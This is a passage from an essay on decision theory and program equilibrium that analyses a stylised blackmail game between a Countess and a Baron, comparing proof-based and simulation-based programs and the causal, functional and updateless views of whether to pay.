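That Countess is not really responding to a threat, however. She pays whenever she can prove silence, so she would also pay a Baron whose program always stays silent. She ought to pay only if she can prove that he would otherwise reveal. The obvious way to write this is:

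*If there is a proof that "if I do not pay, he reveals", pay. Otherwise, do not pay.*

This rule makes her pay every Baron, including one who would never reveal anything. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. A proof that she pays is therefore also a proof of the sentence in quotation marks, and finding one makes her pay. So if *P* is "she pays", □*P* → *P*, and by Löb's theorem *P* is provable. The argument doesn't depend on the Baron's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove the bounded version for a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other defects". That program defects against everyone, which contradicts an example given by Critch and colleagues.

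To avoid this, the Countess can ask how the Baron treats some other program that refuses. Barasz and colleagues use this idea in PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. They designed it to take advantage of programs that cooperate unconditionally. Against the charge that this is unfair, LaVictoire and colleagues reply that a person with a cold would not go out and infect friends in order to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. The Countess has at least as good a reason not to pay a Baron who would keep quiet anyway. Her version is:

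*If there is a proof that he stays silent against me, and a proof that he reveals against a program that always refuses, pay. Otherwise, do not pay.*

If we ignore limits on proof length for now, the strict Baron reveals against a program that always refuses, because there is no proof that it pays. But PA can't prove that he reveals. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to show that a given proof doesn't exist, and Kurt Gödel showed that it can't do this if it is consistent. Barasz and colleagues therefore run this second test in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The Baron then passes it. The first test and his own search depend on each other, as the searches of two FairBots do, so she pays and he stays silent. She refuses both a Baron who never reveals and one who always does.

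When proofs are limited in length, the outcome can depend on an unsolved problem. If a search for a proof of up to *k* characters fails, the failure can always be proved by checking every string up to that length, but the proof may be much longer than *k*. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. A sound system can't contain such a proof within the limit, because finding it would make the program cooperate. The search therefore fails and the program defects. Any proof that the failed search leads it to defect must be longer than *k* characters, because otherwise it would be the proof the program was searching for.

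Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be in general. If the strict Baron and this Countess have the same limit, they correspond to DUPOC and PrudentBot, and Duclaux and colleagues can only give a conditional result for that pair. If the Countess can find a short enough proof that the Baron's search against a refuser fails, she pays and he stays silent, with payoffs (10, −10). If she can't, she refuses and he reveals, with payoffs (−100, −100).

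The problem seems to go away if the Countess's limit is far larger than the Baron's. She can then check his failed search string by string. He can argue briefly that she will succeed, because either his search against the refuser fails and her limit is large enough to verify this, or it succeeds, in which case the system is inconsistent and she can prove anything. She should then pay. A Countess with more capacity to reason about the Baron would therefore be easier to blackmail, at least if she uses this rule.

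The rule can also make her pay a Baron who would have done nothing had she refused. This happens if he reveals only against the particular refusing program she uses as a test and stays silent against everyone else. Her test is evidence of how he would treat her only if he responds to refusal itself, rather than to that particular program.

### Running the other program

Proving things about another program may be infeasible if its code is hard to interpret, as Cooper and colleagues note for large neural networks. Running the program is often easier, as long as two programs that run each other can be made to stop.

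Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, achieves this with a small amount of chance:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

When two such programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance *ε* of stopping the chain, so the chance that the chain continues beyond *n* runs is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, and the average number of runs is 1/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so they all cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move.

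The unconditional cooperation creates an opening for exploitation, so *ε* must not be too large. Use the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose that the other player submits a program that defects with probability *q* against this one. The simulated copy receives the same input as the real program and can't tell that it is a simulation, so it also defects with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program therefore defects with probability (1 − *ε*)*q*. In this game, a player's own defection gains them 1 and the other's defection costs them 3, so the deviator gets

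3 + *q* − 3(1 − *ε*)*q* = 3 − *q*(2 − 3*ε*).

This is no more than the 3 from cooperation as long as *ε* is at most 2/3.

In his 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that this program also cooperates with the proof-based ones. Its code guarantees that it cooperates if DUPOC does. DUPOC's code guarantees that DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program does. Together these give □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "Oesterheld's program cooperates with DUPOC", and *P* follows by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot needs a weaker test, because Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability *ε* even against a program that always defects. A version of PrudentBot whose required probability of defection in that test is 1 − *ε* or lower will cooperate with it. Any two of these programs form an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so players who choose different methods can still cooperate. The exact-copy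 program does not cooperate with any of them.

Blackmail works in the same way when one program simulates and the other looks for proofs. A simulating Baron stays silent with probability *ε*. Otherwise, he runs the Countess's program against his own, then stays silent if it pays and reveals the secret if it refuses. By the argument just given for DUPOC, a Countess who pays only if she can prove that he will stay silent does pay him.

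The condition on *ε* is much looser for the Baron. If the Countess refuses with probability *q*, he reveals with probability (1 − *ε*)*q*, and she gets

−10(1 − *q*) − 100(1 − *ε*)*q* = −10 + *q*(100*ε* − 90).

Refusing gains her nothing as long as *ε* is at most 0.9, which matches the earlier threshold of a 10 per cent chance of revelation. If he demanded 99 instead of 10, *ε* would have to be at most 0.01.

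Simulation also gives the Countess a simple test for a threat. She can run the Baron's program against one that always refuses, and pay if it reveals. The Baron doesn't need the random element, because his program runs hers, hers runs his against the refuser, and the refuser answers without running anything. His program reveals against the refuser, so she pays and he stays silent. She needs no proof about a failed search, but a Baron who reveals only against her chosen refuser would still fool her.

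### Which punishments a simulating program can carry out

A simulating program can respond only to what the other program does when it runs, so it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. This removes the problem of the extra space but limits which threats the program can make.

Oesterheld's 2018 program can respond only to the single action it simulates. If it ran two simulations, each of which could start two more, the simulations might never end. With two players, this limit rules out punishments that depend on a longer history. With three, it can also make it impossible to identify the culprit. Suppose player 1 must punish whichever of the others defected first. If she simulates player 2's program and it defects, it may only be responding to a defection by player 3.

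Cooper and colleagues get round this by having each program first draw a random "time step". At step 1 it acts at once. At later steps it simulates all the programs at each earlier step, then responds to the whole history. The chain ends because every simulation is at an earlier step than the program that started it. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that a lottery over outcomes can produce, provided that each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. This folk theorem is almost as broad as Tennenholtz's.

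Without shared random numbers, they can sustain less, because a player can gain by deviating only some of the time. Suppose player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or greedily keeps it all. Player 2's program can be greedy with probability *q* and base that choice on a random number that stays the same in all of player 1's simulations of it, so she learns nothing new by simulating more steps. She then detects greed with probability at most *q*. If she keeps her money whenever she detects it, player 2 gets at least (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) dollars on average, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4 for any *q* between 0 and ½. Occasional greed is profitable because it gains player 2 an extra $4, while the punishment costs only $2.

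In this game, a different simulating program can make the threat work. Player 2 submits a program that returns the money. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program twice with independent random numbers, and sends the $3 only if that program returns the money both times. Player 2's average payoff from being greedy with probability *q* is now (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³, which is never more than 2.

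Even cleverer simulators cannot carry out some punishments. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can take 14 instead, unless both the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. The other two must therefore punish him together, but without shared random numbers, one may detect his cheating when the other does not. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation in this game, leaving aside programs that punish by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain it, because each of them detects directly that the cheat's text is different.

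The Baron faces neither obstacle. He has to punish only one person, and she loses ten times as much from revelation as she saves by refusing. Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared random numbers. It covers games, including the Baron's, in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only one player's action. Programs that use simulation can therefore sustain every point in the triangle of equilibrium payoffs at which he gets more than 0. Refusal with silence, where he gets exactly 0, needs no simulation.

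Even the absurd equilibria near the third corner remain. The Countess can pay every time while the Baron reveals nine times in a hundred anyway, which gives him 1 and her −19. His revelations follow a fixed pattern across the time steps, and her program refuses to pay if he departs from it, even by revealing less often. Predicting behaviour instead of comparing texts makes the Baron's threat much more robust, but it rules out almost none of the outcomes the threat could support.

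## The view that paying is rational once the threat is made

A pair of programs can be stable whether the Countess pays or refuses, so stability doesn't settle what she should do when a threat arrives. Causal decision theorists think she should clearly pay. The Baron has bound himself, and she knows it. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses, and nothing she does now can change the fact that he made the threat.

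Evidential decision theorists also think she should pay, although they disagree with causal decision theorists about Newcomb's problem. She already knows that the Baron has threatened her, so refusing would not be evidence that he had left her alone. The argument assumes that nobody else will learn what she does. If refusing would deter future blackmailers, she should count that as an ordinary benefit of refusing.

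### Blackmail for one dollar

Followers of functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares proposed, instead refuse most blackmail, because they choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends paying in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

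Schwarz starts from a case much like the Baron's, in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If she knew he was irrational enough to expose her instead of paying, even though exposing her would hurt them both, she would leave him alone. The usual lesson is that irrationality can be an advantage, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing to pay is rational.

Schwarz then reduces the demand to a single payment of $1, which would save you from ruin. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will respond, but not perfect, so even a firm refuser might receive the demand. You are certain you will never face anything similar again, so refusing is useless as a signal. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Refusers seldom receive such demands, but he considers this irrelevant to someone who has received one: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the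 table." He admits that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

One commenter pointed out that a functional decision theorist would pay a sufficiently fallible blackmailer if the demand was small enough. Suppose he threatens only people he expects to pay, and misjudges both payers and refusers with probability *e*. If the demand is *d* and the harm is *L*, someone who always refuses loses *eL* on average, and someone who always pays loses (1 − *e*)*d*. Refusing loses less if *e* is below *d*/(*L* + *d*). For the Countess, this threshold is 1/11. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, it is about one in 100,000. Few real blackmailers are that accurate, which may partly explain the intuition that one should obviously pay. Schwarz replied that a reliable enough blackmailer is still possible, and the two theories do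 disagree about him.

Schwarz also questions whether refusers do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. Refusers do better only if we also count how rarely they receive the demand. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should count this. But which design does best depends on the environment, since someone might set out to punish agents who follow functional decision theory. To judge a theory of choice, he would rather compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He can't prove that this is the better test. Each side's test favours its own theory, so we can't decide between the theories by asking which kind of agent "wins".

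Some of Schwarz's other objections apply beyond blackmail. Functional decision theory requires supposing that a fixed procedure gives an output it does not give, which is mathematically impossible. Since anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, it is unclear how to work out what would happen. The same problem made one of the Countess's proof-searching programs pay every Baron. Schwarz also imagines a man who is sure that having a child would make him miserable, but who thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory favoured childlessness, the man probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have the child, which Schwarz finds absurd. A commenter objected that the father's choice can't have been the same, because the father's own existence was not at stake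 in the same way.

Another reply to Schwarz is that someone who sees a threat may be only a version of the target that the blackmailer is imagining. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. This is reasonable for a person, but a program has less right to be sure. Suppose the Baron runs the Countess's program on a simulated threat, and makes the real threat only if the simulated program pays. Her program receives the same input in both runs. If it cares about the real Countess's payoff, causal reasoning can now support refusal:

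- If it expects its other run to pay, it might think itself equally likely to be the simulation or the real program. Refusing would save the Countess 10 if this is the simulation and cost her an extra 90 if it is real, so it should pay.
- If it expects to refuse in every run, it can conclude that this is the simulation, because the Baron would never make the real threat. Refusing keeps him quiet, so it should refuse.

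Either expectation is self-fulfilling. This program can avoid blackmail through ordinary cause and effect. The argument does not help against a Baron who proves what her program will do, because he never runs the program.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Schwarz's position requires distinguishing a rational disposition from a rational act. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit defends this distinction with an example he credits to Schelling. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational, so that neither threats nor torture can move him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

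His other examples are closer to program games. He imagines people who are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive one another, and who never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. One of them then becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out every threat he makes, however bad the result for him. He forces his only companion on a desert island to work as his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who disregards all threats, even when this is worse for him. The threat-fulfiller can see the change, so he no longer has any reason to threaten him.

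One day the threat-fulfiller briefly forgets that the former slave has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The former slave knows that the threat is sincere but ignores it, and they both die. Parfit holds that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for the former slave and better for no one.

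Becoming a threat-ignorer might require the slave to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. He would then have a self-interested reason to acquire this belief, but Parfit denies that such a reason is evidence that the belief is true. If the self-interest theory is true, the belief is false, because the two are incompatible, and if the theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it gives us reason to adopt.

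According to Parfit, a threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody ignores threats, while a threat-ignorer gains only when there are threat-fulfillers, and then only by avoiding a loss. Likewise, the Countess can get at best 0 by refusing, which is what she would have had if threats were impossible, while the Baron can gain 10. Parfit thinks it may be better for each person to acquire both dispositions, whatever others do, but worse for everyone if all of them do so, because anyone might make a mistake.

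### Can a rational policy require an irrational act?

David Gauthier rejected this separation. He first defended constrained maximisation, on which people should keep mutually beneficial agreements in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma and otherwise do what is best for themselves. Darwall (2022) explains that Gauthier considered this the correct theory of rational conduct as well as the one people should adopt. Edward McClennen defended a related idea, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if one of its steps looks like a mistake when the time comes. A resolute Countess would therefore refuse to pay if refusing was her best plan.

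A puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows the appeal of this approach. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You can't fool him. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking seems pointless, but if you know this in advance, you can't form the intention. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that it is rational to drink. You would gladly spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that would convince the scholar, and deciding to drink gets you the same money with less discomfort.

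Gauthier does not extend this to every commitment. He argues that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than you would have expected to be if you had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because you end up ill but much richer. Carrying out a single failed threat does not pass, because the Baron gets −100 if he reveals the affair and would have had 0 if he had never threatened anyone. He therefore can't rationally carry out the threat, and if he knows this, he can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had earlier argued that it can be rational to carry out failed deterrent threats, and he withdraws that argument here.

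This test also counts against the Countess's refusal. If she commits to refuse and the Baron threatens her anyway, refusing gives her −100, whereas without the commitment she would have paid and got −10. So in a single case where her commitment has failed to deter him, Gauthier's later view agrees with Schwarz's.

Gauthier counts more acts as rational when they belong to a general policy. A Baron who threatens many people can rationally carry out a failed threat if the policy as a whole leaves him better off, which with the usual payoffs takes more than ten successes for each failure. A Countess whose policy of refusal has deterred at least ten other blackmailers, each of whom would have got 10 from her, can refuse on the same grounds. However, no such policy can include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would lose the threatener more than the whole policy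 gains. He also suggests that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, since the rational response may be a policy of resisting them.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) attacks this reliance on past benefits. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer once saved the islander's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. He will soon be free if he hands over the coconut, but will die if he refuses. On Gauthier's later view he should refuse, because his disposition has been good for him on the whole. Parfit sees no reason why a past benefit should require the islander to die now, and this seems right. Gauthier could require a disposition to be beneficial at the time of acting, but then it would also be rational to break a promise whenever doing so was secret and advantageous, and his defence of keeping agreements would fail.

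Parfit also considers an exchange about nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that intending to retaliate could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition, and that the harmful acts that result are unwelcome side effects.

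A program can't have the disposition without the acts, because a reader would notice any exception in its code. Parfit would not accept this as a defence of the acts. He argues that an act can be irrational even if the agent's dispositions make it unavoidable, as long as nothing else prevents the agent from acting differently.

### Two decisions about one program

For programs, the classical position separates the choice of code from the choice of output, which explains why the Countess's best choice seemed to depend on when she made it. If her owner chooses her code before the Baron reads it, the owner should submit a program that refuses. If the Baron makes the threat anyway, the better output is "pay". The same causal rule supports both choices, because submitting code is an earlier move in a larger game. This is no more paradoxical than Schelling's house-buyer making a bet that he would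 later like to cancel. If the Baron has already bound himself when the owner submits the code, a refusing program can no longer help, and the owner should submit one that pays.

Defenders of refusal reply that a causal reasoner who foresees this will bind itself if it can. The classical theorist agrees, but such a commitment doesn't make the reasoner a functional decision theorist. If it rewrites its code on Tuesday, the change can deter only Barons who read the code after that. It has no causal reason to prepare a refusal for a Baron who bases his threat on a copy made on Monday, so it will still pay him. A threatener can also plan for such changes. Parfit's slave gets free only because the threat-fulfiller foolishly failed to commit himself to ignoring changes in the slave's dispositions.

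A one-line program that always refuses makes no choice, so only its owner's decision to submit it can be rational or irrational. A program that calculates causal expected utility will pay when threatened, and a Baron who reads it will know this. A causal decision theorist who wants to avoid blackmail should therefore submit a program that doesn't reason causally about threats.

Gauthier objects that a rational agent should not have to outwit her own rationality. Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if following it would lead people to stop believing it, and he denies that being self-effacing makes a theory false. His answer keeps the classical position consistent, but the position is still an unsuitable rule to write into a program that threateners can read, at least when they read it before committing.

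Schwarz would solve this problem by changing what the agent wants. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, causal decision theory itself supports refusing. If hurt pride makes submitting worse for the Countess by an extra *x*, she prefers to refuse when 10 + *x* is more than 100, which requires *x* to be above 90. But a fixed amount of pride won't protect her from larger threats. With *x* at 100, she would pay if the Baron threatened harm of 200, and he loses nothing by making a bigger threat if it works. Her pride would have to grow with the threat, and it would then have much the same effect as a rule of refusal.

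### A theory of commitment

A 2026 proposal treats functional and updateless theories as accounts of how agents should bind their future choices, not as rivals to causal decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, whatever it observes later. Decision theory, on this proposal, concerns which choices are rational. Both sides already agree that the Countess should commit to refusing if she can do so before the Baron predicts her response. She can't foresee every such case, but she can make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. She will then refuse when a functional decision theorist would, without having to claim that refusing changes the past.

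This removes much of the disagreement. Schwarz can call refusing to pay an insane choice and still advise an engineer to build in a commitment to refuse, and Yudkowsky and Soares can keep most of their practical advice.

The proposal does not settle what the general commitment covers, because what counts as "best" depends on the agent's earlier beliefs and on how it expects others to respond. The proposal also assumes that making the commitment is obviously good. This may be nearly right for people, because hardly anyone has predicted them in enough detail for earlier predictions to matter. It is less clear for a program, because a Baron may have kept a copy of the program from before the commitment.

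The disagreement is clearest if the Countess has never considered the matter before the Baron's threat arrives. She has made no commitment, so on the commitment reading she should pay. A functional decision theorist in her position would still refuse, provided the Baron was a good enough predictor.

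## The view that a well-chosen program refuses

A functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the Baron's threat, because she thinks her decision determines more than her own act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to an action. Anyone who correctly computes the function's value gets the same answer. They hold that a rational agent chooses the output with the best results, given that the same output will occur wherever someone computes the function, including in other agents' predictions.

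Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one working properly and showing a different total while the other still shows 7,336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, since replacing one with a green model leaves the other pink.

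It therefore matters how the Baron predicts the Countess. His prediction depends on her procedure if he reads her code and works out what it does, but not if he has only noticed that people with large houses tend to pay. In the second case, a functional decision theorist treats his prediction as a fixed fact, just as a causal decision theorist would.

### A world that runs the Countess twice

Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, describes the agent's whole situation as a program. It takes no input, so its code alone determines its output, and somewhere inside it are calls to the agent. For the Countess, it could look like this:

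```
def world():
    if baron_model() == "refuse":
        return 0
    if countess() == "pay":
        return -10
    return -100
```

`countess()` returns what she does if threatened, `baron_model()` is whatever the Baron computes to predict this, and the outer function returns her payoff. The first two lines of the body cover the case where he expects her to refuse and makes no threat. The two inner programs may look nothing alike, as long as they give the same output.

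A causal reasoner treats the call to `countess()` as the only thing she controls. If `baron_model()` has returned "pay", paying is worth −10 and refusing −100, so she pays. Using a version of Newcomb's problem, Nesov argues that passing the agent's action to the world as an explicit input tempts the agent to consider only that input and neglect the prediction, which matters just as much. He would rather leave the input out and have the agent find every place where its output affects the result. The Countess's output affects the result in two places, the call to `countess()` and the Baron's model of her procedure. If her procedure outputs "refuse", so does the model, and the world returns 0.

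It may seem odd to choose the output of a program that is already determined. Nesov's answer is that the agent doesn't know its own output until it has decided, but it can still prove statements about what would follow:

- If `countess()` returns "pay", `world()` returns −10.
- If `countess()` returns "refuse", `world()` returns 0.

Her code then selects the action with the better consequence, so she refuses. This makes the first statement true only because its "if" clause is false. Such statements earlier led a proof-searching Countess to pay every Baron. If she could prove beforehand that she would refuse, she could also prove that paying would earn her a million, and she would then pay. Nesov relies on the agent normally being unable to prove such things about itself. The discussion under his post suggests, as a safeguard, having the agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't.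 A sound proof system then can't prove that the agent won't take a given action.

The safeguard doesn't guarantee that she will find the proofs she needs. To prove the second statement, she has to know that `baron_model()` and `countess()` always agree, which Nesov assumes. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same gap. Their formula for functional decision theory requires a graph showing what depends on the procedure's output, and they call working out such a graph from observation perhaps the largest problem still open. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formally compares the operations that different theories perform on a graph of Newcomb's problem. The graph is often easy to draw for programs that read each other's code, but it is much less clear what to draw for a Baron who knows the Countess socially and has a fair idea of her character.

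### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the theory to Mechanical Blackmail, a case from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running. She predicts the agent perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the blackmail letter. The agent has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

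The blackmailer's software does the work of Schelling's bond, so there is no question of her backing down. The three theories assign these values to the agent's options:

| Theory | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pay |
| Evidential | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pay |
| Functional | −$1,000 | $0 | refuse |

Causal and evidential reasoners pay here for the same reasons they would pay the Baron. A functional reasoner compares two possible outputs of its procedure for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer starts the program and collects $1,000, but if it is "refuse", she never starts it.

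The functional agent uses the letter to learn which input her procedure has received, and therefore which output she is choosing. But she doesn't hold the letter's arrival fixed while comparing the options, because whether it arrives depends on the output. Schwarz thinks this is the mistake, since the letter *has* arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal reasoners also imagine something impossible, namely a perfect predictor who gets this one decision wrong. A deterministic program has only one possible output, so comparing its options under any theory means supposing things that won't happen. I think this answers the charge that functional theory is uniquely confused, though it doesn't settle which impossible supposition to use.

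With a perfect predictor, refusing costs nothing, because a refuser never receives the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, and paying costs $1,000. The functional agent therefore refuses, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the chance of error is above 0.1 per cent, she pays. (They give 0.011 per cent as an example of an error rate at which she would pay, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11.)

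Agents following the same theory pay in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she gets there. Causal and evidential reasoners would see no reason to pay after arriving, so the driver predicts that they won't and leaves them in the desert. A functional reasoner would pay, so he rescues her. She pays the driver but refuses the blackmailer because a prediction that she will pay leads the driver to rescue her and the blackmailer to threaten her.

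The theory also does not tell agents to act as though they controlled everything that their acts are evidence for. In another of the paper's cases, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential reasoner pays, because after receiving the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound. But paying has no effect on the termites, so those who pay simply lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. Causal and functional reasoners both refuse.

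### Choosing the whole policy

Updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same verdict on blackmail by a slightly different route. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe it informally as keeping to the commitment you would have chosen earlier, if you had foreseen the situation you are now in. In its later form, it selects

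π* = the policy π that maximises E(*u* | my policy is π),

where a policy π gives an action for every possible observation, *u* is the agent's utility, and E is the average according to the agent's *earlier* beliefs, before it has observed anything.

One illustration is a problem known as counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The Countess's refusal works in the same way if the Baron sometimes misjudges her. She accepts a loss of 100 in the rare case where he threatens her anyway, because the same policy deters him the rest of the time.

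In Dai's first version, the agent chose its response to each observation separately. This can fail. Suppose the Baron can make his threat in a white letter or a blue one, and uses whichever colour the Countess would pay. If she expects to pay the blue letter, refusing the white one gains her nothing, because he will send the blue. If he might send a white one by mistake, she does better by paying that too. The same reasoning applies to the blue letter, so she can end up paying both, although refusing both would have left her with 0. Comparing whole policies avoids this. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to apply their theory to whole policies, but they leave this out of most of their paper because it matters only when several agents are involved.

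An agent that already follows the best policy gains nothing from bonds or from rewriting its own code. Demski and colleagues prove a simple version of this, assuming that an agent's results depend only on how it behaves. Any policy that includes self-modification then does exactly as well as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the theorem unsatisfying because it treats the agent as choosing its response to everything in a single calculation, which is too large for any realistic agent. Assuming that results depend only on behaviour also excludes anyone who punishes agents for how they reason.

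The formula doesn't favour targets over threateners. Demski and colleagues point out that causal and evidential reasoners can't credibly promise retaliation that would also hurt them, because they won't want to carry it out when the time comes. An updateless Baron can make such a promise credibly, because if a policy of threatening looked best from his earlier beliefs, he will reveal the affair when the Countess refuses, however much he loses by it.

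### How many threateners have to be responsive

The Countess's refusal prevents a threat only if the threatener takes it into account. Suppose that a share *r* of the threateners she might face do so, and that the rest threaten her regardless. If her policy is to pay, they all threaten her, and she gets −10. If her policy is to refuse, the first group leaves her alone and the rest carry out their threats, so she gets −100(1 − *r*) on average. Refusing is better only if *r* is above 0.9.

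The calculation is the same as for a fallible predictor, because a refuser suffers equally whether she is threatened because a predictor erred or because the threatener is obstinate. For a demand *d* and a harm *L*, always refusing beats always paying if *r* is above 1 − *d*/*L*. In Mechanical Blackmail, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. In the Baron's case, it would be only 50 per cent if he demanded 50 instead of 10. Refusal is therefore easiest to justify when the demand is large relative to the harm, and hardest when someone demands very little and threatens ruin, which is the kind of case Schwarz uses against it.

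The Countess has to estimate *r* before any threat arrives. Once she has a policy of refusal, every threat she receives comes from someone who is unresponsive or mistaken. Each one will look like evidence that refusing is pointless, and against that threatener it is pointless. The benefit of refusing is that other people don't threaten her, which she doesn't observe. She can't estimate *r* from the threateners she does meet, since they would look the same whether *r* was 0.5 or 0.95. She would have to compare how often she receives threats to how often people who pay receive them.

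The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same whatever she does. But *r* may change if threateners who expect targets to reason this way can make themselves unresponsive.

### Paying just rarely enough

The Countess does not have to refuse every time to deter the Baron. She can pay quite often, because he profits from a threat only if she pays more than ten times in eleven.

The idea comes from work on bargaining. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, describes two players who would each get 12 from the deal that one of them thinks is fair, and 8 if they fail to agree. The other player demands a deal that gives him 14 and her 9. If she accepts, others will learn to make similar demands. But she can safely accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11, because he still does worse than he would have by offering the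 fair deal. She should accept less than her fair share only if the other player also gets less than his. Yudkowsky notes that his definition rules out giving in to blackmail.

Samin (2024), in *How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)*, extends the idea to threats by using chance, building on a puzzle in Yudkowsky's later fiction. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose she considers an equal split fair (what counts as fair is a separate difficulty) and he offers her $4. She accepts with probability just under 5/6, so he gets just under $5 on average, less than if he had offered her half. She still gets her $4 most of the time. A commenter proposed accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an equal split the proposer's best choice, but she would accept the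 $4 only 40 per cent of the time, instead of about 83 per cent.

Samin recommends the same approach to threats. If the Countess pays just under ten times in eleven, a responsive Baron leaves her alone. An unresponsive Baron threatens her anyway, and her average payoff is then

−10 × 10/11 − 100 × 1/11 ≈ −18.2.

Over all threateners, she gets about −18.2(1 − *r*). This is better than always paying if *r* is above 0.45, and better than always refusing if any threateners are unresponsive. No other probability of paying is worth considering. If she pays less often than this, she loses more to unresponsive threateners without deterring any more threateners. If she pays more often but not always, everyone threatens her and she sometimes suffers the harm as well.

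| Share of responsive threateners | Always pay | Always refuse | Pay just under 10 times in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −100 | −18.2 |
| 0.3 | −10 | −70 | −12.7 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −50 | −9.1 |
| 0.8 | −10 | −20 | −3.6 |
| 0.95 | −10 | −5 | −0.9 |

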